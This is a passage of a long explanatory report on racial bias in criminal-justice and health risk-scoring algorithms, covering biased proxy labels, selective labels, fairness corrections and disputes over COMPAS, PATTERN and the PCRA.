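| Black men | 50 | 25 |
| Hispanic men | 42 | 15 |
| White women | 34 | 4 |
| Black women | 27 | 7 |
| Hispanic women | 28 | 5 |

White women were more likely than Black women to have a new arrest or return to custody, but less likely to have a violent arrest. Black men were about a sixth more likely than white men to have a new arrest or return to custody, and almost twice as likely to have a violent arrest. Predicting violent arrests instead may therefore not shrink the racial gap in scores.

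### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The clearest demonstration that a label can cause a racial disparity comes from medicine. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product that affected millions of people. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The cost records were sound, and the predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients.

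The researchers could detect this because they had the patients' health records as well as their scores. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the software rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors decided whether to admit those between the 55th and 97th, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

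Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated how many Black patients the software failed to select. In a simulation described in NIHCM's *Research Insights*, they replaced patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients at the threshold were equally healthy regardless of race. Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the size of the bias, though people often misquote it as the result of retraining the software on a better label.

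The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure. They did this without collecting better cost data or setting a different threshold for each race.

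*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) turns this case into a general definition. A proxy is biased if, when it is predicted as well as possible for each group, people with the same prediction differ by group in the outcome that matters. In the hospital case, Black and white patients with the same expected cost had different amounts of illness. As with arrests, comparing predicted with actual cost would not have revealed the problem. Mhasawade and colleagues add that some repairs, such as fitting a separate model for each group, may improve predictions of a biased proxy while making the score less fair as a measure of the true outcome.

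### How far the comparison with crime holds

In both cases, designers used a number that the institution already collected. Medical spending depends on access to care as well as illness, and arrests depend on policing as well as offending.

But hospitals could check their proxy against the same patients' diagnoses and test results, so the researchers could both measure the bias and train a replacement. Courts have no equivalent record of who actually reoffended. Surveys can estimate offending for a whole group, but not what a particular defendant did after release.

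Newer methods do not remove this obstacle. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested one, called AEquity, on the hospital case. Using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, AEquity could identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. A court could run a similar comparison, but rearrest, violent rearrest and reconviction all depend on the police making an arrest.

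Health care costs uniformly understated Black patients' needs, whereas arrests seem to overstate Black people's offending for drugs but not for violence, so no single correction would suit both types of offense. The harm also comes from opposite errors, since a patient loses extra care if the score is too low, while a defendant may lose their freedom if it is too high.

People disagree more about what a court should predict than about what a health system should. Few would defend giving extra care to expensive patients ahead of sick ones, but people disagree about whether a high chance of shoplifting justifies keeping someone in jail, and better data would not settle that. A designer who chooses to predict "any arrest" has in effect decided that it does, perhaps without noticing.

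### PATTERN's general and violent scores

PATTERN scores the same people on two labels, general and violent recidivism, with separate formulas for each sex. The formulas use largely the same facts, but the label changes how much each fact counts. For men, the criminal history category contributes up to 40 of a possible 109 points on the general score, but only 15 of 71 on the violent score. A history of violence contributes up to 7 points on the general score and 14 on the violent one.

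For its 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice tested all four formulas on 40,293 people released in the year ending September 2019. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group's outcome rate and that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A minus sign means that the group had the outcome less often, so PATTERN overpredicted its risk relative to white people's. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

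| | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −6.6 | +4.9 |
| Hispanic men | −4.3 | +1.3 |
| Asian men | −9.3 | −2.1* |
| Native American men | +12.5 | +1.4* |
| Black women | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic women | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Asian women | −9.9* | −3.3* |
| Native American women | +11.1 | +2.2* |

For Black people, the violent scores err in the opposite direction from the general scores, underpredicting risk rather than overpredicting it. The reversal is clear for men. Compared with white men who had the same score, Black men had 29 percent lower odds of any recidivism but 46 percent higher odds of a violent arrest. The two errors are about equally large once one allows for violent arrests being rarer. The underprediction of violence is small for Black women and Hispanic men, and there is no sign of it for Asian people, though the figures for Asian women come from only 96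 people. Native American people do not fit the pattern, because the general scores greatly underpredict their risk.

Both errors for Black men have grown. In the National Institute of Justice's previous review, which covered people released a year earlier, the general score overpredicted Black men's risk by 5.0 points and the violent score underpredicted it by 3.7. The law requires a review every year, but in January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* still listed the August 2024 review as the latest revalidation of PATTERN. Everyone in that review left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, so the reviewers had to calculate the scores afterwards from old files.

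These results confirm that the choice of label can determine whether a tool is too harsh or too lenient towards a group. But a poor label cannot by itself explain why the general score overpredicts for Black people, because the reviewers checked that score against the same label it was built to predict. There must be another cause, perhaps inputs that carry different information about different groups. Changes in arrest rates since the tool was developed may contribute, but they cannot fully explain the overprediction for Black women, because the tool already overpredicted their risk in the data its designers used. If arrests for minor offences also overstate Black people's offending, the general score exaggerates that offending by more than the table shows.

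The violent label does not remove the gap in false positives either. Among men with no violent arrest, the violent score put 47 percent of Black men and 29 percent of white men in the medium or high class. On the general score, the corresponding rates were 41 and 19 percent. The ratio between the groups is lower on the violent score, about 1.6 compared with 2.1, but the difference is still 18 points. So the violent score wrongly flags Black men more often than white men, even though it underestimates Black men's risk relative to white men with the same score. Both can be true because Black men had nearly twice white men's rate of violent arrests.

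The choice matters to prisoners because a low score shortens their time in custody. Prisoners with eligible offences earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those in the minimum or low class on both scores can earn five more. Among the 5,157 women in the review, the general score alone would have disqualified 625 from the extra days, and the violent score alone 47. Among the 35,136 men, the numbers were 2,445 and 1,597. Some of these people could not have earned credits anyway because of their offence. The general score placed 21 percent of Black women in the medium or high class, compared with 20 percent of white women, although white women were more likely to be rearrested or returned to custody within three years.

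Violence is a better outcome for a prison to predict, but if a prison used only the violent score, most of the people it flagged would not go on to have a violent arrest. The violent score ranks men about as well as the general score, with an AUC of 0.77 for both, but it predicts a much rarer event. Of the men it classed as medium or high risk, 32 percent had a violent arrest. For the general score, 68 percent of the men in those classes had the outcome it predicts.

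PATTERN's reviewers have also tried to reduce the racial differences without changing the label. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) fitted a new version with a penalty that grows as the relationship between score and rearrest diverges by race. They also required that a more serious record never lower a person's score, which could otherwise happen when a model is fitted to equalize calibration. Calibration within racial groups improved, and the overall AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. However, the new scores are fairer only as predictions of rearrest. If rearrest is a biased proxy for offending, Mhasawade and colleagues' warning applies, and the change could make the scores less fair as predictions of offending.

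### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a model is trained to predict arrest as a proxy for crime, adding an input can improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime. This contradicts designers' usual assumption that extra inputs do no harm, since a model can ignore the useless ones.

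Their main example is neighbourhood, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose police detect half of all offences in one area and a quarter in another, and defendants from each area commit an average of six offences over a few years. Two men, one from each area, both have two past arrests. This suggests that the man from the heavily policed area committed about four offences and the other man about eight. Because two arrests are weak evidence, a sensible forecast would fall between each man's estimate and the average. If it falls halfway, the first man is expected to commit five future offences and the second seven. But the first man can expect 2.5 arrests and the second only 1.75. A model trained on arrests will therefore use neighbourhood to raise the first man's score, even though he is expected to commit fewer offences.

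The general rule concerns the direction of two relationships. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z the extra one. Cov(Y, Z | X) is the covariance of Y and Z among people with the same X, and is positive if the two tend to rise together. When the model's prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves predictions of Y if

average Cov(Y, Z | X) and average Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs,

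or if the first is zero. In the example, the covariance of neighbourhood policing with arrests is positive and its covariance with offending is negative, once past arrests are equal.

An input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if its covariances with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs match. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' formula for the average squared error implies that, in the linear case, an input helps only if its covariance with the true outcome is more than half its covariance with the proxy. Suppose that, among people with the same record, living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of arrest (the proxy) by 10 percentage points and the chance of offending (the true outcome) by 2. A model that includes neighbourhood overstates the difference in offending by 8 points, while one that omits it understates the difference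 by only 2. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, more information is better, as designers assume.

Whether adding an input improves predictions of behaviour depends on how strongly the input is related to actual offending. In a simulation of the neighbourhood example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that the simpler model, which left out neighbourhood, predicted behaviour better when neighbourhood had little effect on it and worse when the effect was strong. They also analysed 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

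The rearrests in this test were real, but the researchers had to simulate the offending. They tried a range of assumptions about whether people arrested in high-policing districts offend more or less than others of the same age and record. The model without location predicted offending better when these people were assumed to offend less, and the model with location did better when they were assumed to offend sufficiently more. Arrest data cannot show which assumption is true, so a designer who includes location is assuming, without confirmation, that they offend sufficiently more.

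Many tools already leave out location, so the finding matters more for other inputs that might work in a similar way, such as COMPAS's questions about housing and employment. People without a stable home or job may spend more time where police can see them, which could raise their chance of arrest more than their chance of offending. It is unknown whether this effect is large enough to make the questions harmful.

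Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the hospital data to train two models to predict future medical costs. One used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They measured the true outcome by whether a patient had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Whatever the number of places in the programme, the smaller model found more of these patients and selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Because the smaller model dropped 22 inputs at once, the test cannot identify which of them made the larger model worse.

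## Unequal inputs and missing outcomes

A risk-assessment tool can give Black and white defendants different scores even when it ignores race and its designers have chosen a sensible label. The inputs, such as earlier convictions, may differ between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way after release. A second problem is that courts only find out how defendants behave after release if a judge releases them, so designers have to build and test the tool without outcomes for those who stayed in jail. Three economists estimate that in New York City the unequal inputs produce a substantial racial gap in scores, while the missing outcomes mainly make the scores less accurate.

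### Why leaving race out does not remove its influence

If two people behave alike but unequal policing gives one of them a longer criminal record, a tool that adds points for convictions will give that person a higher score, even without using race as an input.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, turn this into a formula for tools that add up weighted inputs, as most do. They describe each defendant by "misconduct potential": if released, a person either would or would not miss a court date or have a new arrest. For each input k, let βₖ be its weight in the tool, and let Γₖ be the average difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap in scores between Black and white defendants with the same potential is then

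Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ, summed over all the inputs.

Suppose a felony conviction adds 10 percentage points to predicted risk, and Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have one than white defendants with the same potential. That input adds 0.8 points to the gap in average predicted risk. Other inputs could offset it, and the total gap could by chance be zero.

This was not the case in New York City. Arnold and colleagues built a model of this kind from 12 inputs covering age, sex, current charge and criminal history. The table gives the percentage of defendants with some of these characteristics.

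| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 34 | 43 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 24 | 33 |
| Earlier violent conviction | 9 | 15 |
| Earlier rearrest while awaiting trial | 21 | 25 |
| Current violent charge | 13 | 17 |
| Current drug charge | 25 | 25 |
| Current drink-driving charge | 7 | 3 |

These raw differences may reflect differences in misconduct between the groups rather than unfair inputs. But all 12 inputs still differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential (the evidence was weaker for drug charges), and nearly all of them raised Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants'. The average predicted risk was 34.1 percent for Black defendants and 31.1 percent for white defendants, a gap of 3.0 points. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was still 2.5 points. Dropping one suspect input would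 probably do little to narrow the gap, because many inputs contribute to it and the model would shift some of the dropped input's weight to related ones.

### Selective labels

To calculate that 2.5-point gap, Arnold and colleagues needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which courts have no record of. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a judge's decision determines which outcomes enter the data. Between 2008 and 2013, New York City released 77 percent of white defendants and 70 percent of Black defendants before trial. The rest stayed in jail because a judge refused bail or they could not pay it.

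Missing outcomes can badly distort a model's predictions. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. At the hearing, the judge notices things the record omits and jails the 40 who seem most likely to commit misconduct. Of the 60 released, 12 commit misconduct. Of the 40 jailed, 24 would have done so if released. The true rate for all 100 is 36 percent, but a model trained on the released defendants will predict 20 percent. A test on released defendants would appear to confirm that prediction.

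The effect of missing outcomes on racial comparisons depends on how well judges identify high-risk defendants. If judges jail Black defendants more readily and pick out the riskiest, the released Black defendants will look safer than Black defendants as a whole. If their choices are no better than chance, the released defendants will be representative and the missing outcomes won't bias the comparison.

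### How lenient judges reveal the missing outcomes

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) gets around the problem by comparing judges. New York City assigns bail judges to shifts by rota, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned a judge nearly at random. The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges, some of whom released 85 percent or more of their defendants.

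A judge who released everyone would reveal the misconduct rate of all defendants, including those other judges would have jailed. No judge did this, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolated from judges with different release rates. Lenient judges release riskier people, so misconduct among released defendants rises with a judge's release rate. Suppose judges who release 70 percent of defendants see misconduct in 30 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 36 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 39 percent at full release. Arnold and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve for each race and estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

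They used the same method to test an algorithm. They trained a machine-learning model on released defendants, using the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set its threshold so that it recommended release for 73 percent of all defendants, the city's actual release rate. They extrapolated again to estimate the share of defendants who would both be recommended for release and commit misconduct. The estimate was 22.6 percent for white defendants and 21.3 percent for Black defendants.

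Dividing these figures by the misconduct rates shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct if released, the algorithm recommended release for 65 percent of white defendants (22.6 out of 34.6) and 49 percent of Black defendants (21.3 out of 43.6). The calculation needs only group averages, so nobody has to guess how any particular jailed person would have behaved.

### The eight-point gap

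Arnold and colleagues define algorithmic discrimination as a difference in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. They calculate this difference separately for people who would commit misconduct and people who would not, then average the two, weighted by the number of people in each category. The average difference was 7.9 percentage points in favour of white defendants, or 76 percent of the overall 10.4-point gap in release recommendations. The abstract of the working-paper version, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), gives 8 points and 77 percent, although its text also has 76.

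A simpler formula inspired by the PSA also produced a gap, of 6.7 points, so complex machine learning was not the cause. The missing outcomes also had a smaller effect than one might expect. When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, their estimate of discrimination fell by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Most of the 7.9-point gap in New York comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. In this group, the algorithm recommended release for a larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants. It also favoured white defendants among people who would not commit misconduct, but at this release rate the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. ProPublica's main complaint was about a somewhat different error, that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants who then had no new arrest.

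The 76 percent is very hard to interpret because people with the same misconduct potential can have very different risks beforehand, just as two drivers who both avoid an accident may not have driven equally safely. Suppose every defendant has either a 20 or a 60 percent chance of misconduct, and a tool predicts each person's chance exactly. It recommends release for those with a 20 percent chance and jail for those with a 60 percent chance. In one group, 80 out of 100 people have a 20 percent chance, and in the other only 50 out of 100 do.

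This tool makes the same recommendation for people with the same risk. Yet among people who would not commit misconduct, it recommends release for 89 percent of the first group and 67 percent of the second. Among people who would, the figures are 57 and 25 percent. By Arnold and colleagues' definition, discrimination accounts for 26 points, or 85 percent, of the 30-point gap in the tool's recommendations. Their result for New York therefore does not mean that three quarters of the disparity would disappear if an algorithm judged everyone's risk correctly.

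Arnold and colleagues use this definition partly because judges may break US anti-discrimination law if they release Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential at different rates. The definition is similar to requiring equal error rates, and they acknowledge that other definitions can conflict with it. Among New York defendants with the same recommendation, white defendants tended to have lower misconduct rates than Black defendants, so by the standard of predictive parity the algorithm was, if anything, too lenient towards Black defendants.

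### The assumptions behind the estimate

The method requires judges to be assigned almost at random. Arnold and colleagues checked this and found that defendants' characteristics barely predicted how lenient a judge they would get. The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who goes free. This assumption would fail if, for example, some judges set bail conditions that made the people they released less likely to commit misconduct.

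The extrapolation is the least certain step, since no judge released everyone. The choice of curve made little difference in the 2021 study, where three kinds gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points. The 2024 results depended more on that choice. When Arnold and colleagues corrected their 12-input model for missing outcomes, the gap in scores was 2.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with a quadratic curve.

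Random assignment cannot correct biased records, because police and courts decide what counts as misconduct. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, some Black defendants with "misconduct potential" behave no worse than white defendants without it. The gap between defendants who behave alike would then probably be larger than the estimate. In the 2024 work, the gap in scores was 2.4 points for a model that predicted only rearrest and 1.1 points for one that predicted only missed court dates. Unequal policing could explain the difference, but so could one outcome being more common than the other.

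### Removing the racial differences from the inputs

Arnold and colleagues also developed a correction, published as *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025). According to the 2024 draft, they first estimate how much each input differs between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, using the judge method to fill in the missing outcomes. They then subtract that difference from the input for every Black defendant. In the felony example above, the input would fall from 1 to 0.92 for a Black defendant with a conviction and from 0 to −0.08 for one without. Finally, they fit a new model to the adjusted inputs.

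A more common method subtracts the whole racial difference in each input. This generally does not meet Arnold and colleagues' standard, because part of the difference may reflect a difference in misconduct. Their adjustment leaves that part in place.

The repair reduced the gap in scores to zero, as its design guarantees, and the new model's mean squared error (the average squared distance between prediction and outcome) was 12.1 percent lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this combination a rare "free lunch". The accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone cut the error by 12.5 percent. Adjusting the inputs to remove the racial differences reduced that gain slightly.

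The conventional model was also a weak baseline. Its error was 0.24, roughly the same as giving every defendant a score equal to the average misconduct rate estimated in 2021. Still, removing the gap reduced accuracy very little, and two other ways of removing it were about as accurate. One constrains the weights so that the inputs' contributions cancel out. The other subtracts the average gap from Black defendants' scores.

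Courts that do not assign judges at random could probably use these methods too. When Arnold and colleagues applied them only to released defendants, the remaining gap was between 0.2 and 0.4 points. But both kinds of tool may be unlawful, conventional ones because they give Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and adjusted ones because they explicitly use race to prevent this.

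### Whether models amplify bias

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, arguing that models like COMPAS worsen the bias in their data. They begin by estimating the effect of race on COMPAS scores with three methods designed for causal questions. The first gives extra weight to some people so that Black people and everyone else have similar characteristics on average. The second matches Black people with similar people of other races and discards anyone without a good match. The third, called a causal forest, uses many decision trees to compare people within small groups of similar people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that Black people receive scores 12 to 19 percent higher than similar people of other races.

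In their argument about biased arrests, discussed earlier, they describe the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates. But the data they list for this analysis contain COMPAS scores and no rearrests, so the figures must concern scores and are not direct evidence of biased arrests. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the raw estimates of 0.12 to 0.19 could refer to either of two versions of the score. If the score is classed as high or low, Black people are 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to be in the high class. If it runs from 1 to 10, the difference is less than a fifth of a point.

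A causal reading requires the comparison to account for everything else that differs by race and affects the score. According to the article's text, the controls included criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Its table of variables includes sex, year of birth, marital status, language, agency, and legal and custody status, but not earlier arrests, convictions or charges, nor income or home address. The table also includes the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score itself, so controlling for it could hide part of the racial difference.

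The estimates are therefore better read as a gap between people who are similar on a few characteristics. Some of the gap may reflect unfair inputs, and some may reflect criminal history that predicts reoffending equally well for everyone. Since COMPAS does not use race, it matters which inputs produce the gap, but the estimates cannot show this. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, makes the related criticism that researchers often use these data as a benchmark without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

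To support the claim about amplification, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on the same data. COMPAS classed Black people as high-risk 2.07 times as often as others, and the new model did so 2.66 times as often. They express this as a 20.58 percent increase in bias, and attribute 20.58 percent of the final bias to the model and the rest to the data. This attribution is an arithmetic error, because an increase of about 21 percent over the original makes up only 17 percent of the new total.

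A larger problem is that the "bias in the data" in this experiment is the racial disparity in COMPAS's own scores. A model trained to imitate COMPAS exaggerated that disparity. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably amplifies the bias in its own training data at least as much, but the experiment does not test this.

The exaggeration may come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no classes. Suppose COMPAS classes 30 percent of people with one set of characteristics as high-risk, and 60 percent of people with another. A model that gives everyone the more likely class will flag nobody in the first set and everybody in the second. If Black people are more common in the second set, the racial disparity grows. This can happen with any model that classifies people this way, so the concern is legitimate. Using the predicted probabilities of 30 and 60 percent would avoid the exaggeration.

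### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then added fairness constraints to their models. One model had to class equal shares of Black people and others as low-risk, and another had to have equal error rates for both groups. They compared the predictions with ProPublica's records of new arrests, after correcting the error Barenstein had found. The table shows percentages calculated from their counts for 1,244 people, with Black people first and everyone else second.

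| | Equal shares: before | Equal shares: after | Equal error rates: before | Equal error rates: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as high risk | 35 / 13 | 2 / 1 | 48 / 22 | 25 / 10 |
| Classed as high risk, among people with a new arrest | 59 / 31 | 5 / 4 | 76 / 50 | 49 / 28 |
| Classed as high risk, among people without one | 18 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 27 / 10 | 8 / 3 |

The first constraint equalized the two groups' results by putting about 98 percent of each group in the low-risk class. Such a model harms few people through false positives, but it predicts almost nothing. The second constraint produced a more useful model, but its error rates were still unequal. This may be because Cofone and Khern-am-nuai appear to have trained and constrained the models on COMPAS's classifications and used arrests only for this final check.

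Under the first constraint, the share of correct predictions about arrest fell from 73 to 59 percent for Black people and from 76 to 72 percent for others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy in predicting arrests is the wrong measure. If arrests exaggerate Black people's offending, a model that predicts arrests less well might predict crime just as well or better.

That is possible, but their data contain no measure of offending that could confirm it. They also argue that anyone who thinks COMPAS is biased should expect that a fairness constraint would not make its predictions of reoffending less accurate. This does not follow, because a constraint can overcorrect or correct in the wrong way. Requiring equal shares would be the right correction if the groups reoffended at equal rates, but the evidence on violent offences makes that doubtful.

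Emily Black and colleagues' work on "model multiplicity" gives them a better argument. For most prediction problems, many different models are about equally accurate, and some have smaller racial disparities than others. A designer who looks for one of these may be able to reduce the disparity without losing accuracy, even if the arrest records are sound. The New York results support this more directly, because Arnold and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy from removing a racial gap and found it was tiny.

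### Age in ProPublica's regression

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica found a racial gap in scores between otherwise similar defendants because its regression controlled for age based on a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses it.

Suppose scores fall steeply between the ages of 18 and 25, but a regression treats everyone in that range alike. If the Black defendants in the range are younger on average, they will have higher scores because of their age, and the regression will attribute the difference to race.

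Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues tested this by plotting raw scores against age. The lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no prior record and the least risky answers to every question, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. Under the formula, that edge would be a straight line, but it was curved. After subtracting this curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" except through age and criminal history.

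The cautious wording is appropriate because the method assumes that, for most ages, the data include someone with the lowest possible risk on every factor other than age. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history, but they had no data on the 12 work and education items or the 10 substance abuse items. The method also assumes that COMPAS doesn't use age in combination with other inputs, though it might.

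Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that Northpointe said they had mistaken a "clearly informal description" of a straight-line relationship for a technical one. The company added that the guide was no place to discuss how the formula transforms its variables. The researchers answered that the description was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily make the same mistake. They took Northpointe's reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age, as they had suspected.

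The company also objected that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas the score uses arrests. When they redid part of their analysis with arrests, the relationship between scores and criminal history became somewhat clearer. The length of the questionnaire has caused similar confusion. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items assess people's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues say the violence score uses no more than 26 items.

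ProPublica's error rates do not depend on this regression. But Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. A model can therefore produce unequal error rates without any hidden use of race.

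## Differences in reoffending rates

A tool may produce unequal error rates like those of COMPAS and the age-only model without being flawed. If two groups reoffend at different rates, even a tool that estimates everyone's risk correctly will usually flag a larger share of the group with the higher rate, including a larger share of its members who never reoffend. This was Northpointe's main reply to ProPublica. The arithmetic is sound, but whether the disparity is fair is a separate question, and people on both sides often confuse the two.

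### A correct score with unequal errors

Suppose everyone has either a 20 or a 60 percent chance of reoffending, and a tool scores everyone correctly. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have a 60 percent chance, and the court flags all of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60 percent risk (flagged) | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, reoffend / do not | 300 / 200 | 150 / 100 |
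| People at 20 percent risk (not flagged) | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend / do not | 100 / 400 | 150 / 600 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33 percent) | 100 of 700 (14 percent) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25 percent) | 150 of 300 (50 percent) |

In both groups, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk in each. Yet the false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A as in group B. ProPublica found much the same pattern in Broward County, with gaps of similar size. The invented groups have overall reoffending rates of 40 and 30 percent, close to Barenstein's corrected figures of 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants. A difference in base rates of this size is therefore enough to produce a gap like the one ProPublica found, though the similarity does not prove that it caused the gap in Broward County.

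The gap arises because the people who do not reoffend are a different mix in each group. In group A, a third of them had a 60 percent risk beforehand and happened not to reoffend. In group B, only a seventh did. For any correct score r and threshold t, the false positive rate is

sum of (1 − r) over people with r ≥ t, divided by the sum of (1 − r) over everyone in the group.

Both sums depend on how many people have each level of risk, so a group's average risk does not determine its false positive rate. A third group of 1,000 people who all have a 40 percent risk would have the same base rate as group A, but the court would flag nobody, and the false positive rate would be zero.

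Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The marginal people, those right at the threshold, show whether a court starts flagging each group at the same level of risk. Error rates also average over everyone else, so they can change while the threshold stays the same. If police began arresting people in group A for trivial offenses and added 500 people at 20 percent risk, the group's false positive rate would fall from 33 to 20 percent, even though the court would treat the original 1,000 exactly as before.

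### Evidence from federal probation

This explanation fits real tools only if people with the same score reoffend at roughly the same rate in each group. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) tested this for the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers fill in when someone begins supervision. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, social ties, substance abuse and motivation to change, and add up to at most 18 points. Officers use the score to decide whom to supervise most closely and what help to offer. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which developed the tool.

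Skeem and Lowenkamp matched each Black person with a white person on age, sex and type of offence, for a total sample of 33,074. They followed everyone's arrests for at least a year and for nearly three years on average. The table shows the percentage of Black people, then of white people, with a new arrest.

| PCRA class | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 / 10 | 2 / 2 |
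| Low to moderate | 30 / 27 | 8 / 7 |
| Moderate | 49 / 48 | 16 / 14 |
| High | 62 / 66 | 23 / 19 |

Within each risk class, similar shares of Black and white people had a new arrest. Overall, 31 percent of the Black people and 24 percent of the white people had one, so most of that difference came from a larger share of Black people being in the higher risk classes.

Skeem and Lowenkamp also tested whether adding race improved predictions of arrest based on the score alone. For any new arrest, neither adding race nor letting the score's effect differ by race significantly improved the predictions. Both results depend on a strict significance cutoff of 0.001, which they chose because trivial differences become significant in a sample this large. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, both additions would have been significant. The differences were small, and they were clearest among all 48,475 eligible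 people, before matching. In that group, white people had 19 percent lower odds of a new arrest than Black people with the same score, which goes against the idea that the PCRA is too harsh on Black people.

The average score in the matched sample was 7.4 for Black people and 6.2 for white people, a difference of 1.14 points before rounding, or about a third of a standard deviation. Before matching, the difference was 1.9 points. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the matched difference, and work and education for another 28 percent. The number of earlier arrests alone contributed 0.32 points.

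Skeem and Lowenkamp deny that criminal history is merely a stand-in for race. By the definition they adopt, it would be one only if race alone best predicted new arrests. Race had only a 0.05 correlation with new violent arrests, compared with 0.21 for criminal history. They conclude that criminal history is a mediator, a step on the path from race to later arrest. But criminal history would pass the same test if heavy policing gave Black people longer records and then more new arrests.

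They also reject the suggestion that biased records are simply predicting biased arrests. Criminal history predicts violent arrests about equally well for both groups, and the PCRA's other items improve the prediction further. Neither point rules out biased policing, because an item such as joblessness could predict arrests by exposing people to the police as well as by leading to crime. Their better evidence is that similar tools also predict self-reported offending. This shows that the scores track actual offending to some degree, but not that a given score implies the same amount of offending in each group.

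Differences in reoffending rates explain the disparity better for some tools than for others. PATTERN's general score overpredicts recidivism for Black people relative to white people with the same score, so unequal base rates cannot account for all of its disparity.

### One threshold for everyone

If a score means the same for everyone, the natural rule is to use one threshold for everyone. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives this rule by looking for the pretrial release policy that maximizes public safety, with no further constraint. Several popular definitions of fairness instead require a different threshold for each race.

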